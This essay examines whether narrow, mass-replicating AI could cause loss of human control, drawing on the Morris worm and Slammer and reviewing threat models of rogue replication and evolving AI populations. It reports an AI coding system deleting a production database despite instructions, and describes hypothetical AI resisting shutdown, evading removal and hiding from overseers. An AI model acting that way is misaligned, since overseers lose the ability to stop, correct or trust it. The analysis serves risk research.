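# Can Narrow, Mass-Replicating AI Cause Loss of Control? The Evidence from Computer Worms

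## Replication, autonomy, learning and intelligence as separate properties

In writing about AI safety, loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer stop it, constrain it or reverse its effects. Most accounts of a catastrophic loss of control assume an AI that matches or exceeds human ability. A rival claim is that a far more limited system could cause one by copying itself quickly, acting without people and adapting a little as it goes. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without a person starting each copy, provide evidence going back to 1988 for checking that claim. The AI experiments and incidents of 2026 add to this evidence.

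### Four properties

A program replicates when it makes working copies of itself on other machines. Researchers call this autonomous replication when an AI system does it without human help. Autonomy is the capacity to act without a person directing each step. Learning is a change in behaviour that results from experience. Intelligence here means competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

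Replication, autonomy, learning and intelligence can each occur without the others. A chain letter replicates, but only when people forward it, and it has no intelligence and does not learn. A thermostat can run a heating system for years without supervision, but it does not copy itself or improve with experience. A phone keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary and suggests words from it, but the owner still chooses what to type. Intelligence is the hardest of the four to find alone. A language model that answers questions on law, medicine and mathematics, with no tools and no memory between conversations, comes close because it does not start tasks by itself or copy anything. It does adjust to what the user wrote earlier in the conversation, which is a short-lived form of learning.

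An ordinary worm replicates and acts autonomously, and needs neither learning nor intelligence. The rival claim concerns a narrow learner, a system that also adapts from experience, but only within a limited range of tasks, and lacks broad human-level ability.

Published definitions sometimes combine these properties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines autonomous replication as copying, spreading across computing infrastructure and adapting to obstacles, all without human assistance. A worm that spreads but never adapts does not meet that definition, and a reader who relies on the definition may mistake a demonstration of copying for one of adapting. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for the most advanced AI models under the EU's AI Act, lists operating autonomously, learning new tasks adaptively and self-replication in separate entries,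 though it groups self-replication with self-improvement.

The properties need separate entries because the evidence for each can differ. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the studies on each of eight properties, using models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for agency, which they define to include autonomy, complexity of goals and generality, "weakly plausible". They found two studies on autonomous replication, whose findings conflicted, and rated that evidence "speculative". These grades describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities.

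### Four things called learning

"It adapts as it goes" can describe four quite different processes, and they differ in what a later copy inherits.

A program may adapt to a particular machine during a single attempt by trying something else when one approach fails. Language models can do this without changing their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, cite research in which models adjusted their behaviour as they processed new information, while their weights stayed fixed. The adjustment is lost when the attempt ends, so the next copy starts without it.

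What a copy learns need not be lost if the copy leaves notes for later copies or posts them where other copies can read them. Those copies can then reuse what worked. The underlying model doesn't change, so deleting the notes or cutting off access to them undoes the learning.

Learning can also change the model itself, by altering its weights. Every copy made from the altered version then carries the change without relying on notes. This is what machine-learning researchers usually mean by training. It takes far more computation than running the model, and the new weights still have to reach the other copies.

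Sometimes people do the learning. Developers watch where their malicious program fails, fix it and release a new version. The adaptation depends on them and stops when they lose interest or are arrested, even though the program seems to evolve to a defender who sees only the successive versions. We can learn a good deal from such cases about how dangerous a family of programs can become, but almost nothing about whether a program can adapt alone, which is the part of the rival claim most in doubt.

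### What counts as losing control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal loss-of-control events, called it "poorly defined to date".

The definitions differ most on whether control can be regained. The European Commission text refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be brief. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses on scenarios where regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of an AI coding system that wiped a production database after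 explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the EU wording covers that event, but the two stricter wordings clearly do not.

Their own solution is to speak of degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They placed these on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Three bands came out of the exercise:

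- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. In their view it does not count as loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The other four fall here.

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold at which the US government, in 2011, counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

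The bands are useful, but their measurement has a weakness that matters for worms. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both axes, so no scenario on their graph could score high on one and low on the other. One program might do billions of dollars of damage in an afternoon and then disappear, while another might stay on thousands of machines for years and cost little. These outcomes point to different dangers, which a single cost figure can't distinguish.

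Definitions of loss of control also differ over how capable the system must be. Stix and colleagues quote two, from the RAND Corporation and from a group of scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025, that apply only to general-purpose AI. Under those wordings a narrow system could not cause loss of control, so the rival claim would be false by definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI "far below the level of superintelligence", through disruption alone. That seems right under this definition, but a long power cut also stops people from achieving their goals, and a definition that broad makes the rival claim true too easily.

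The definition from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, falls between these. They describe a state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unintended outcomes. Their paper is about general-purpose systems, but the definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is, and it is easy to turn its three verbs into questions of fact. The definition at the head of this section is a version of theirs.

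The word "operator" needs a change before the definition fits worms. Uuk and colleagues likewise define control from the developer's side, as the ability to predict and steer a system reliably. A worm whose author kept no means of recalling it would fail that test at the moment of release, even if network engineers stopped it an hour later. The harder and more informative test is whether anyone at all could stop it. So three tests apply to each case:

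1. Could anyone stop it? Stopping means that the number of active copies falls and stays down. A few survivors on neglected machines do not count against it.
2. How long did that take? The answer means little without the speed of the damage beside it, since a response within a day is no help if the harm was complete in the first hour.
3. Was the harm reversible, and at what cost?

Reversibility needs its own test because stopping a process does not repair its effects. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down.

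None of the tests depends on motive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, because the two call for different responses. The distinction hardly applies to a worm, which can survive attempts to remove it without having a goal in any real sense.

### The arithmetic of spread

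Replication gets its force from compounding, and epidemiologists have a standard way to describe it. Suppose each copy of a program makes *c* attempts a day to create another, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders remove a fraction *m* of the existing copies each day. The growth rate is then

r = c × p − m

If r is positive, the number of machines the population occupies grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69 divided by r. If r is negative, the number falls.

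Suppose two hypothetical programs both have m = 0.6. Each copy of the crude one makes 1,000 attempts a day and succeeds once in a thousand, so it produces one new copy a day on average, r is 0.4, and the population doubles in about 1.7 days. Each copy of the skilled one makes one attempt a day and succeeds half the time, so it produces half a copy a day on average, r is −0.1, and the population halves about every week. If each program starts with 100 copies, after ten days there are about 5,500 copies of the crude one and 37 of the skilled one.

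The crude program grows faster because it makes 1,000 times as many attempts, even though each is 500 times less likely to succeed. This is the rival claim in its simplest form. The formula shows only that intelligence is not the sole route to a positive r. Intelligence can still improve the attempt rate, the chance of success and the removal rate. The skilled program would match the crude one's growth rate if it made two attempts a day instead of one, or if defenders had trouble noticing it and its removal rate fell to 0.1 a day. Defenders can also act on all three quantities, and the the crude program starts to decline once its removal rate exceeds one per copy per day.

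The formula describes averages, so an outbreak that begins with one copy may still die out by chance. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, an outbreak of the crude program has a 60 per cent chance of dying out if it starts with one copy, and a less than 1 per cent chance if it starts with ten.

Exponential growth also slows as a program fills the machines that are open to it, because more of its attempts land on machines it already occupies. The effective growth rate becomes c × p × s − m, where *s* is the share of machines still free. The crude program stops growing when *s* has fallen to 0.6. If cleaned machines can be infected again, the population levels off at 40 per cent of the machines. If cleaning also closes the way in, the number of copies falls after the peak, and the program will have been on about two thirds of the machines by the end of the outbreak. This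 limit on the size of an outbreak, called saturation, depends on the number of vulnerable machines and not on how clever the program is.

There are two further limits on how far numbers can replace ability. First, if a program has no way into a certain kind of machine, p is zero and r is −m, however many copies there are. Second, *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) derives a more general limit for populations of AI agents whose copies work independently. More copies raise gains and losses in the same proportion, so the population declines, whatever its size, if the probability of success is below a critical value. That value is the loss rate divided by the number of copies gained per success. In the example above, it is 0.0006 for the crude program and 0.6 for the skilled one. Starting the skilled program with 10,000 copies instead of 100 would only postpone its end from about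 46 days to about 92.

Their result changes if the copies learn by sharing notes on what they find. p then rises with the size of the population, and a threshold appears. Groups below it shrink and groups above it grow, even though no individual agent becomes more able. In an illustrative example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs 20 per cent to break even, which the same kind of agents would reach in a group of about 463. Ecologists call this pattern in animal populations the strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and do not say that any existing population is near such a threshold. The theory makes two assumptions that favour growth. The first is that resources never become scarce, so there is no saturation. The second is that each increase in search depth resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures, which rules out obstacles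 that no amount of searching can overcome. Sharing notes would not help agents past an obstacle of that kind.

The other limit is that identical copies tend to fail alike. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If all thousand depend on the same weakness in the same way, and the target either has it or does not, the chance is still one in a thousand. This difference is hidden in the formula because p is an average, which can be the same for a program with a small chance on every machine and for one that always succeeds on a few machines and never on the rest. Copies that had learned different things would fail less uniformly, which is one reason to care whether a program can adapt without its authors. A single repair may be enough to stop copies that cannot adapt. If every owner fixed the weakness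 that the crude program relies on, its p would drop to zero everywhere, r would go from 0.4 to −0.6, and the population would halve about every 28 hours.

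## The threat models that do and do not require general intelligence

A program that multiplies quickly escapes control only if people fail to stop it or repair its damage. Some writers on AI argue that this could happen with a system that can outthink its overseers, and others with one that has little or no intelligence but spreads faster than anyone can clean up after it.

### The argument from general intelligence

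The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, builds his case from numbered hypotheses and claims. Combined with the points that other writers add, the argument has five premises:

1. Human brains are biological machines, so a machine could have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would come to surpass people, because it has more memory, reads faster and can pool the experience of all its copies.
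3. People could build such a system to pursue goals on its own, and those goals might leave out human well-being.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the system would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off.
5. People could not stop an opponent so much more capable than themselves.

Bengio claims only that somebody could build such a system. He says this might happen if a malicious person did it deliberately, if developers misjudged how a system would pursue the goal they set, or if competition rewarded ever more autonomous systems.

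The premise about resources and interruption is called instrumental convergence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects it, pointing out that chess programs far outplay grandmasters but haven't become harder to control. The example is weaker than it seems because a chess program can only choose moves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, puts most weight on the premise that people would lose to a superintelligence. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) summarises his view that a superintelligence would pursue its goals with indifference to human survival, because intelligence does not imply benevolence. In a 2022 scenario of his, quoted in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an AI with internet access persuades an unwitting person to help it build microscopic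 machinery. Nintil complains that writers often assert the premise that people would lose without much detail, and tries to defend it without relying on exotic technology. The essay instead describes an AI that works like a large company whose staff share thoughts, forget nothing and think a hundred times faster than other people. Nintil thinks such an AI would be enough to threaten humanity.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that a very capable system would be sufficient for loss of control. Limited systems could be sufficient too. To rule that out, the argument needs a sixth premise, that any much less capable system would fail at some point.

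The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to supplying that premise. It describes three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. It lists seven relevant capabilities: agentic ability, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, evasion of oversight, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough, but the system would have to use several together, "in sequence, over extended time periods, and in real-world environments".

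That requirement is separate from the report's judgment that AI systems could not yet meet it. The judgment was made in February 2026 and is now dated. The report gave a doubling time of seven months for the length of task that AI agents can complete. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) was citing about four months. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that capabilities were insufficient, but it cited the February report for this, so it is not independent evidence.

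The requirement is persuasive for an AI that escapes its developer on its own initiative, but much less so for a program that somebody releases on purpose, such as a worm. Much of the list describes what an AI would need to outmanoeuvre its supervisors, and a worm on a stranger's computer has no supervisor to deceive. Whoever writes the worm supplies its harmful propensity, and the report itself notes that someone could design a system to undermine control. A worm also does not need a deployer to grant it access, because it breaks in without permission.

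### The argument from spread

No single author gives the argument for limited systems in full. Assembled from several, it has four premises:

1. A program with limited abilities can reach a very large number of machines without help.
2. Those machines matter enough that disrupting them does great harm.
3. The program survives attempts to remove it, through speed, numbers or adaptation within a narrow range.
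4. The harm becomes irreversible, or too costly to reverse, before people regain control.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the harm. Its levels of power run from narrow AI, through "young" AI slightly above human ability, to "mature" AI that has taken over the world. In this classification, an accident in critical infrastructure is possible with narrow AI, but an AI that kills people in order to dominate the world appears only above human level.

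They consider computer viruses with some narrow AI an underexplored risk. They argue that such a virus could cause a global catastrophe if the hardware it affects is spread across the world or can act across the world, and that the danger grows with the number and power of those machines. By catastrophe they mean human extinction or the end of civilisation. They concede that few computer systems could directly harm people at the time of writing, and their route to extinction involves billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots. Their argument therefore depends mostly on what the machines control. The same virus could be a nuisance or a catastrophe depending on that, so it is hard to say how dangerous a given level of AI is without specifying what people have connected to it.

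Dubber and Lazar describe a more immediate version of the threat, in which a military agent plans and carries out cyber operations without human involvement. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed one, but they expect states to try. A state could use such an agent to coerce others by threatening their electricity, fuel and water supplies, and an automatic system could retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed the government that built it. States that fear falling behind may also deploy these agents before testing them properly.

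In their account, replication turns this into a loss-of-control risk. A robot weapon that goes rogue soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the result resembles an industrial accident. A single copy of a cyber agent is just as fragile. But once copies are running on many networks, no single seizure or disconnection ends the threat, and defenders have to find every copy.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than the physical world, because data arrives in standard, labelled formats, and that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage without any adaptive logic. The second objection is that large AI models would be detected when they copied themselves. In response, they cite thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data that large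 organisations did not detect in time. The third is that states could ban such agents. They reply that cyber weapons are cheap, deniable and difficult to verify.

The reply about size is reasonable, though moving stolen data once is easier than running a large model on someone else's hardware for months. The reply about brittleness does not fully answer the objection. Two simple worms can show that fixed code can do enormous damage, but an agent that makes plans can go wrong in many more ways. Dubber and Lazar also stress that defenders could never be certain they had removed every copy, which is a stricter standard than loss of control requires.

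A bigger problem with using Dubber and Lazar's paper to support the rival claim is that their agent is not a narrow learner. It chooses targets, plans an operation and adjusts as it proceeds, which would require several of the abilities on the *International AI Safety Report*'s list. The paper makes a good case that loss of control doesn't require superintelligence, but the agent it describes is still much more capable than a worm.

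### Selection in place of intelligence

Evolution might fill that gap, since it produces effective designs without a designer. It needs reproduction, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how successfully the variants reproduce.

Hendrycks (2023) applied this to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Companies and armed forces compete, their AI systems vary, and the systems that spread may be those that deceive people and gain power. But Hendrycks ties humanity's loss of control to agents more intelligent than humans. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels dropped that condition in a 2026 paper on evolvable AI. Boudry quotes their warning that such systems "might pose risks long before" they surpass human cognition.

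They point out that imperfect attempts to remove an evolving population favour the members that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The growth formula shows how this could work. Take the crude program from the earlier example, which makes one new copy per copy each day, and suppose that defenders raise its removal rate to 1.2, so that its numbers shrink. But suppose ten of its 10,000 copies carry a variation that lowers their removal rate to 0.8, and that their offspring inherit it. After ten days, about 1,350 ordinary copies and 74 variants remain. The total keeps falling until day 17, when it reaches about 630, so defenders who stopped watching on day 15 would have thought they had won. By day 20, there are three times as many variants as ordinary copies, and the population is growing again.

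That example depends on the ten variants. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems currently evolve more like farm animals than wild ones, because people decide which versions to keep and generally prefer obedient ones. In their view, the danger arises only if systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised a good objection to part of this argument, which is that no central breeder is in charge when anyone can copy and modify an AI model. Boudry replied that people are still doing the breeding even when there are many of them, and that thousands of dog breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog rather than one dominant, aggressive kind.

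Experiments in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, are relevant to this dispute. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that copies its own file cannot evolve, because the copy is exact. Hintze tested other forms of reproduction in a sealed environment, using tiny models with at most about 1.2 million parameters. Some of these models did evolve, with selection improving how well they copied themselves, and one lineage came to perform a simple task perfectly.

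However, selection did not reliably favour the variants that would spread furthest. In one experiment it produced a variant that was easy to produce but sterile, and the population died out. In another, some populations evolved a mutation rate of zero and stopped adapting. Larger models were limited by computing time. A model of 600 million parameters, very small by commercial standards, passed on only part of its knowledge, and Hintze estimates that making 100 reasonably good copies would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

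These results count against the idea that any replicating AI will automatically evolve, at least if evolution has to act on the model's weights. The variation could instead be in, for example, the notes that copies leave for one another. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research about the evolvable-AI paper, AI could pass on acquired traits, unlike living things. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accordingly want assessors to examine the whole system around a model and ask whether it can evolve, as well as how capable it is.

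The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and that eradicating them would be very hard. But he predicts that this will lead to a long contest between attackers and defenders, as with computer viruses, in which neither wins permanently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst that experts consider possible. This argument supports regulating early, but it isn't evidence that collapse is more likely.

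### The pathogen analogy

Disease is the strongest analogy for the argument from spread. Viruses and bacteria do not think, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the Black Death killed a third of Europe and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people. Nobody at the time could stop either one, and people have since eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. If mindless replication can do this to humans, who are highly intelligent and strongly motivated to prevent it, then escaping human control does not always require intelligence.

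Boudry replies that new software has not gone through the long process of selection that a pathogen has. The ancestors of the virus behind COVID-19 had spent millions of years infecting other animals, and the versions that spread badly had died out. Müller and colleagues answer that their comparison with COVID-19 was about prevention. Scientists knew before the pandemic which routes a new disease could take to reach humans, and stricter rules could have restricted those routes.

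A better response to Boudry is that software does not need an evolutionary history, because a programmer can design the abilities that a virus acquires through selection. A worm may therefore be highly infectious on its first day. However, its programmer cannot easily build in the ability to keep changing after defenders respond. Pathogens have this ability, which gives them an advantage over a program that is copied exactly.

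Computers are also easier to repair than people. Owners can disconnect a computer, wipe it and restore it from a backup, and a manufacturer can send the same repair to millions of machines within days. No one can restore a dead person, and a vaccine, the nearest thing to a software patch, usually takes far longer to develop and distribute. But computers are more vulnerable in some respects. Millions of them run identical software and so share the same weaknesses, whereas people's immune systems vary. A computer infection can also spread across the world in minutes. And a backup restores only data, so if a hospital's computers fail, restoring them the following week does not help the patients who needed treatment that day.

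The analogy therefore makes it plausible that a mindless replicator could do great harm, but it is a poor guide to how long people would remain unable to stop a software one.

### Rogue replication, the middle position

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has developed a threat model that falls between the two arguments. In 2023 it proposed testing whether AI agents could "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges", as quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). In 2024 it called the resulting danger rogue replication. In this scenario, the population of AI agents has to support itself but does not have to defeat humanity.

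*The AI Risk Spectrum*, which draws on METR's work, breaks replication into steps. The AI earns money, uses it to pay for computing power, installs and maintains copies of itself there, and adapts when circumstances or security measures change. Ordinary obstacles can stop each step, such as an identity check when opening an account or a fault the AI cannot repair. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise divides replication into four capabilities, which it tests with 86 tasks.

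*The AI Risk Spectrum* estimates that a model in a population of this kind would have to handle tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, released in 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks of about two and a quarter hours. Two working weeks is roughly 35 times as long, or about five doublings, which would take about three years at the seven-month doubling time and less than two at the four-month one.

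It also needs suitable hardware. GPT-3, a model from 2020, required about 350 gigabytes of memory. Nintil concluded from this that a powerful AI could copy itself only into large data centres, where a few security-conscious companies could stop it. Reviewers of the essay objected that compressed models might run on much smaller machines, and Nintil accepted that this could change the conclusion.

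Finally, it needs an income. Suppose that each copy earns *w* a day and costs *k* a day to run, and that setting up another copy costs *F*. If the population spends its whole surplus on growth, and *m* is again the removal rate, then

r = (w − k) / F − m

Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy earns $60 a day and costs $50 a day to run, that a new copy costs $200 to set up, and that 2 per cent of copies are removed each day. Then r is 0.03 and the population doubles about every 23 days. If earnings fall to $50, the population halves about every 35 days. A worm has none of these costs because it runs on other people's machines, so it can spread even if nearly all its attempts fail. A population that rents its hardware has to be good at something people will pay for.

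*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats successful rogue replication as a possible route to permanent loss of control, in which the copies that hide best and earn most gradually replace the others. The steps alone don't justify that conclusion, because a small, inconspicuous population might last for years without doing much damage. To become catastrophic, it would have to either grow, which would make it easier to notice, or do something harmful with the machines it already had.

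### Predictions the cases can test

The record of worms cannot test everything. No worm bears on whether people could stop a superintelligence. A single limited program that nobody could stop would establish the argument from spread, whereas a long series of worms that people did stop would only weaken it, since few of those worms adapted by themselves. The experimental record is also thin. Uuk and colleagues attribute their finding of weak plausibility to immature methods of evaluation and caution against reading it as evidence of low risk. Still, the arguments lead to different expectations about things that people can observe:

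1. **How outbreaks end.** If spread can replace ability, some worms should keep growing, or hold their numbers, against an organised response and without new versions from their authors. If it cannot, their numbers should fall once owners repair the weakness the worm relies on.
2. **Who does the adapting.** A narrow learner should get past an obstacle that its makers did not foresee, and later copies should benefit. The argument from general intelligence predicts that a limited program will stall until a person changes it.
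3. **Whether repair works.** The argument from spread requires harm that outruns the response and that owners cannot undo by rebuilding their machines. Large losses followed by recovery within weeks would support only half of it.
4. **Whether attempts make up for ability.** In experiments with AI models, a weak model with many attempts should get about as far as a strong model with few, if numbers are what matter. If broad ability matters more, weak models should stop at obstacles that no number of attempts gets them past.
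5. **How AI populations sustain themselves.** Rogue replication predicts copies that run for weeks on computing power they obtained and paid for themselves, with growth over months. Copies that disappear when somebody closes an account, or that last only as long as an experimenter keeps the machines running, would not meet that description.

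## The Morris worm and Slammer: uncontrolled spread without learning

The Morris worm of 1988 and SQL Slammer of 2003 are the simplest examples for the argument from spread. Both copied themselves and acted without supervision, but neither could learn and neither carried a destructive payload, so the trouble they caused came from copying alone.

### A program that outran its author

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University when he released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. The fullest account of his plan is the federal appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991). According to the court, Morris wanted to demonstrate that network security was inadequate. He intended the program to spread widely without attracting attention and to use too little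 computing time to interfere with anyone's work.

Other accounts of his motive differ. According to the Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris*, he apologised in 2008 and said he had been trying to estimate the size of the internet. A Cornell commission found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences, but it had to infer his reasons because he declined on legal advice to be interviewed, as Meredith (1989) reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist who helped fight the outbreak at Purdue University, refused to guess. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), he noted that the program contained no code to deliberately damage a machine, but also none to halt its spread, and he left open the possibility that Morris had meant to clog the network. Morris tried to stop the worm that night, which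 suggests he had not meant to, although the commission considered his efforts minimal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

Morris expected the worm to return only rarely to machines it had already infected, but the visits were almost constant. He "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth", the security researcher Steven Bellovin later told Computerwoche, a German trade paper. An infected machine was supposed to turn most further copies away, but about one repeat visit in seven produced another copy anyway. Most computers were restarted every week or two, and Morris expected this to clear away any copies that built up. Spafford's chronology includes a computer at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempts between midnight and half past seven in the morning. That many visits would have left about 30 copies on a vulnerable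 machine.

One copy of the Morris worm used little computing time, but dozens could halt a machine. Administrators measure the strain on a computer by the number of tasks waiting for its processor. On the machines that connected a site to the network, that number was usually below ten at night. At the University of Utah, it reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed when the number reached 68.

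Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned, and he phoned a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. the friend posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so overloaded that the warning took more than a day to get through. Morris was the only person who fully understood the program, and he had no way to recall it.

### The figure of 6,000

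The common estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, is poorly supported, though the FBI repeated it in a 2018 anniversary article. The year after the outbreak, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that nobody had made an official estimate. The press figure reportedly began with an estimate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the worm had reached a tenth of the machines there, which somebody then applied to the whole network.

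Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, remembers the estimate as even less rigorous. In *The Submarine* (2005), Graham says he was present when someone guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them. He adds that nobody could have counted the infected machines afterwards, because the remedy was to restart them, which erased all traces of the worm.

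The true number was probably lower. The worm could infect only two makes of computer, and the proportion of vulnerable machines varied from site to site. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 failed attempts in 12 hours because none of the machines it tried was vulnerable. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 machines was a more accurate estimate. Spafford's statement that the worm affected less than 5 per cent of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. These figures are also estimates, not counts, so we can safely say only that the worm infected somewhere in the low thousands of machines.

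Even the lower estimates imply rapid growth. If the worm started on one machine and was on 2,000 machines 12 hours later, it had doubled 11 times, or about once an hour. Restarts every week or two would have removed roughly a tenth of the copies each day, which would barely have slowed growth.

### Two days to clean up

People reacted too late to prevent most of the infections. The first public alert came from the University of California, Berkeley, at 2:38 a.m., more than eight hours after the first machine at MIT was infected. Berkeley issued its first instructions for stopping the worm at about 5 a.m., when the worm had probably already reached most of the machines it would ever infect. At 7:30 a.m., Spafford found Purdue's computers so overloaded that he could not read his mail. He assumed that a familiar hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart.

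That afternoon, staff at Purdue discovered that the worm had got back into machines that already had Berkeley's first repair. The repair was incomplete, and people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known this for more than 12 hours without publicising it. The worm had not changed, although an observer might have thought it had learned to get round the defence.

Information moved slowly because people discussed the attack mainly over the network that was under attack. Many sites disconnected themselves, which kept the worm out but also prevented instructions from reaching them. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning reached the University of Maryland at nine in the evening. GAO found that users who detected the worm did not know whom to tell.

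Better remedies circulated on Thursday night. By Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites had removed the worm, and by the following Tuesday network traffic was close to normal. A few copies kept trying to infect other machines until early December, but the outbreak did not revive. University researchers did most of this work, and government staff played a small part. So people other than the author could stop the worm, even without a plan or central organisation and with badly impaired communications.

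The harm was also reversible. GAO reported that the worm had not destroyed or altered any files, and that the main costs were staff time and lost computing time. The Harvard researcher estimated the total at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure must be too low, since two government laboratories together reported losses of $172,500. Even $10 million is far below the threshold of about $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues place the start of bounded loss of control.

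A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the first conviction under that law. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. On appeal he argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage as well as the break-ins. The Second Circuit disagreed, so someone who releases a worm can be criminally liable for effects they did not want or foresee.

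The outbreak also led to the first organisation for responding to such emergencies. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm*, the Defense Department had a computer emergency response team, known as CERT, set up in Pittsburgh within days. People could report attacks to CERT, and it could coordinate the response, which in 1988 had depended on volunteers and mailing lists.

### Slammer's first ten minutes

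Even a better organised response needs time to act. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. In 2003, Slammer, also called Sapphire, infected far fewer systems than the largest worms, but it spread much faster than any worm before it.

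Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and affected computers running certain Microsoft database software. Most of what we know about its growth comes from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The researchers monitored blocks of internet addresses scattered around the network, including some that no computer was using. Almost all traffic of the worm's type that arrived there had to come from infected machines, so the researchers could use it to estimate how many infection attempts the worm was making across the internet.

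Researchers found that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The copies' combined rate of infection attempts peaked at more than 55 million a second after about three minutes. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. The usual total of "at least 75,000" rounds the 74,856 infected addresses that the researchers recorded in the first half hour. They regard this as a lower bound because their monitors could not detect every infected machine.

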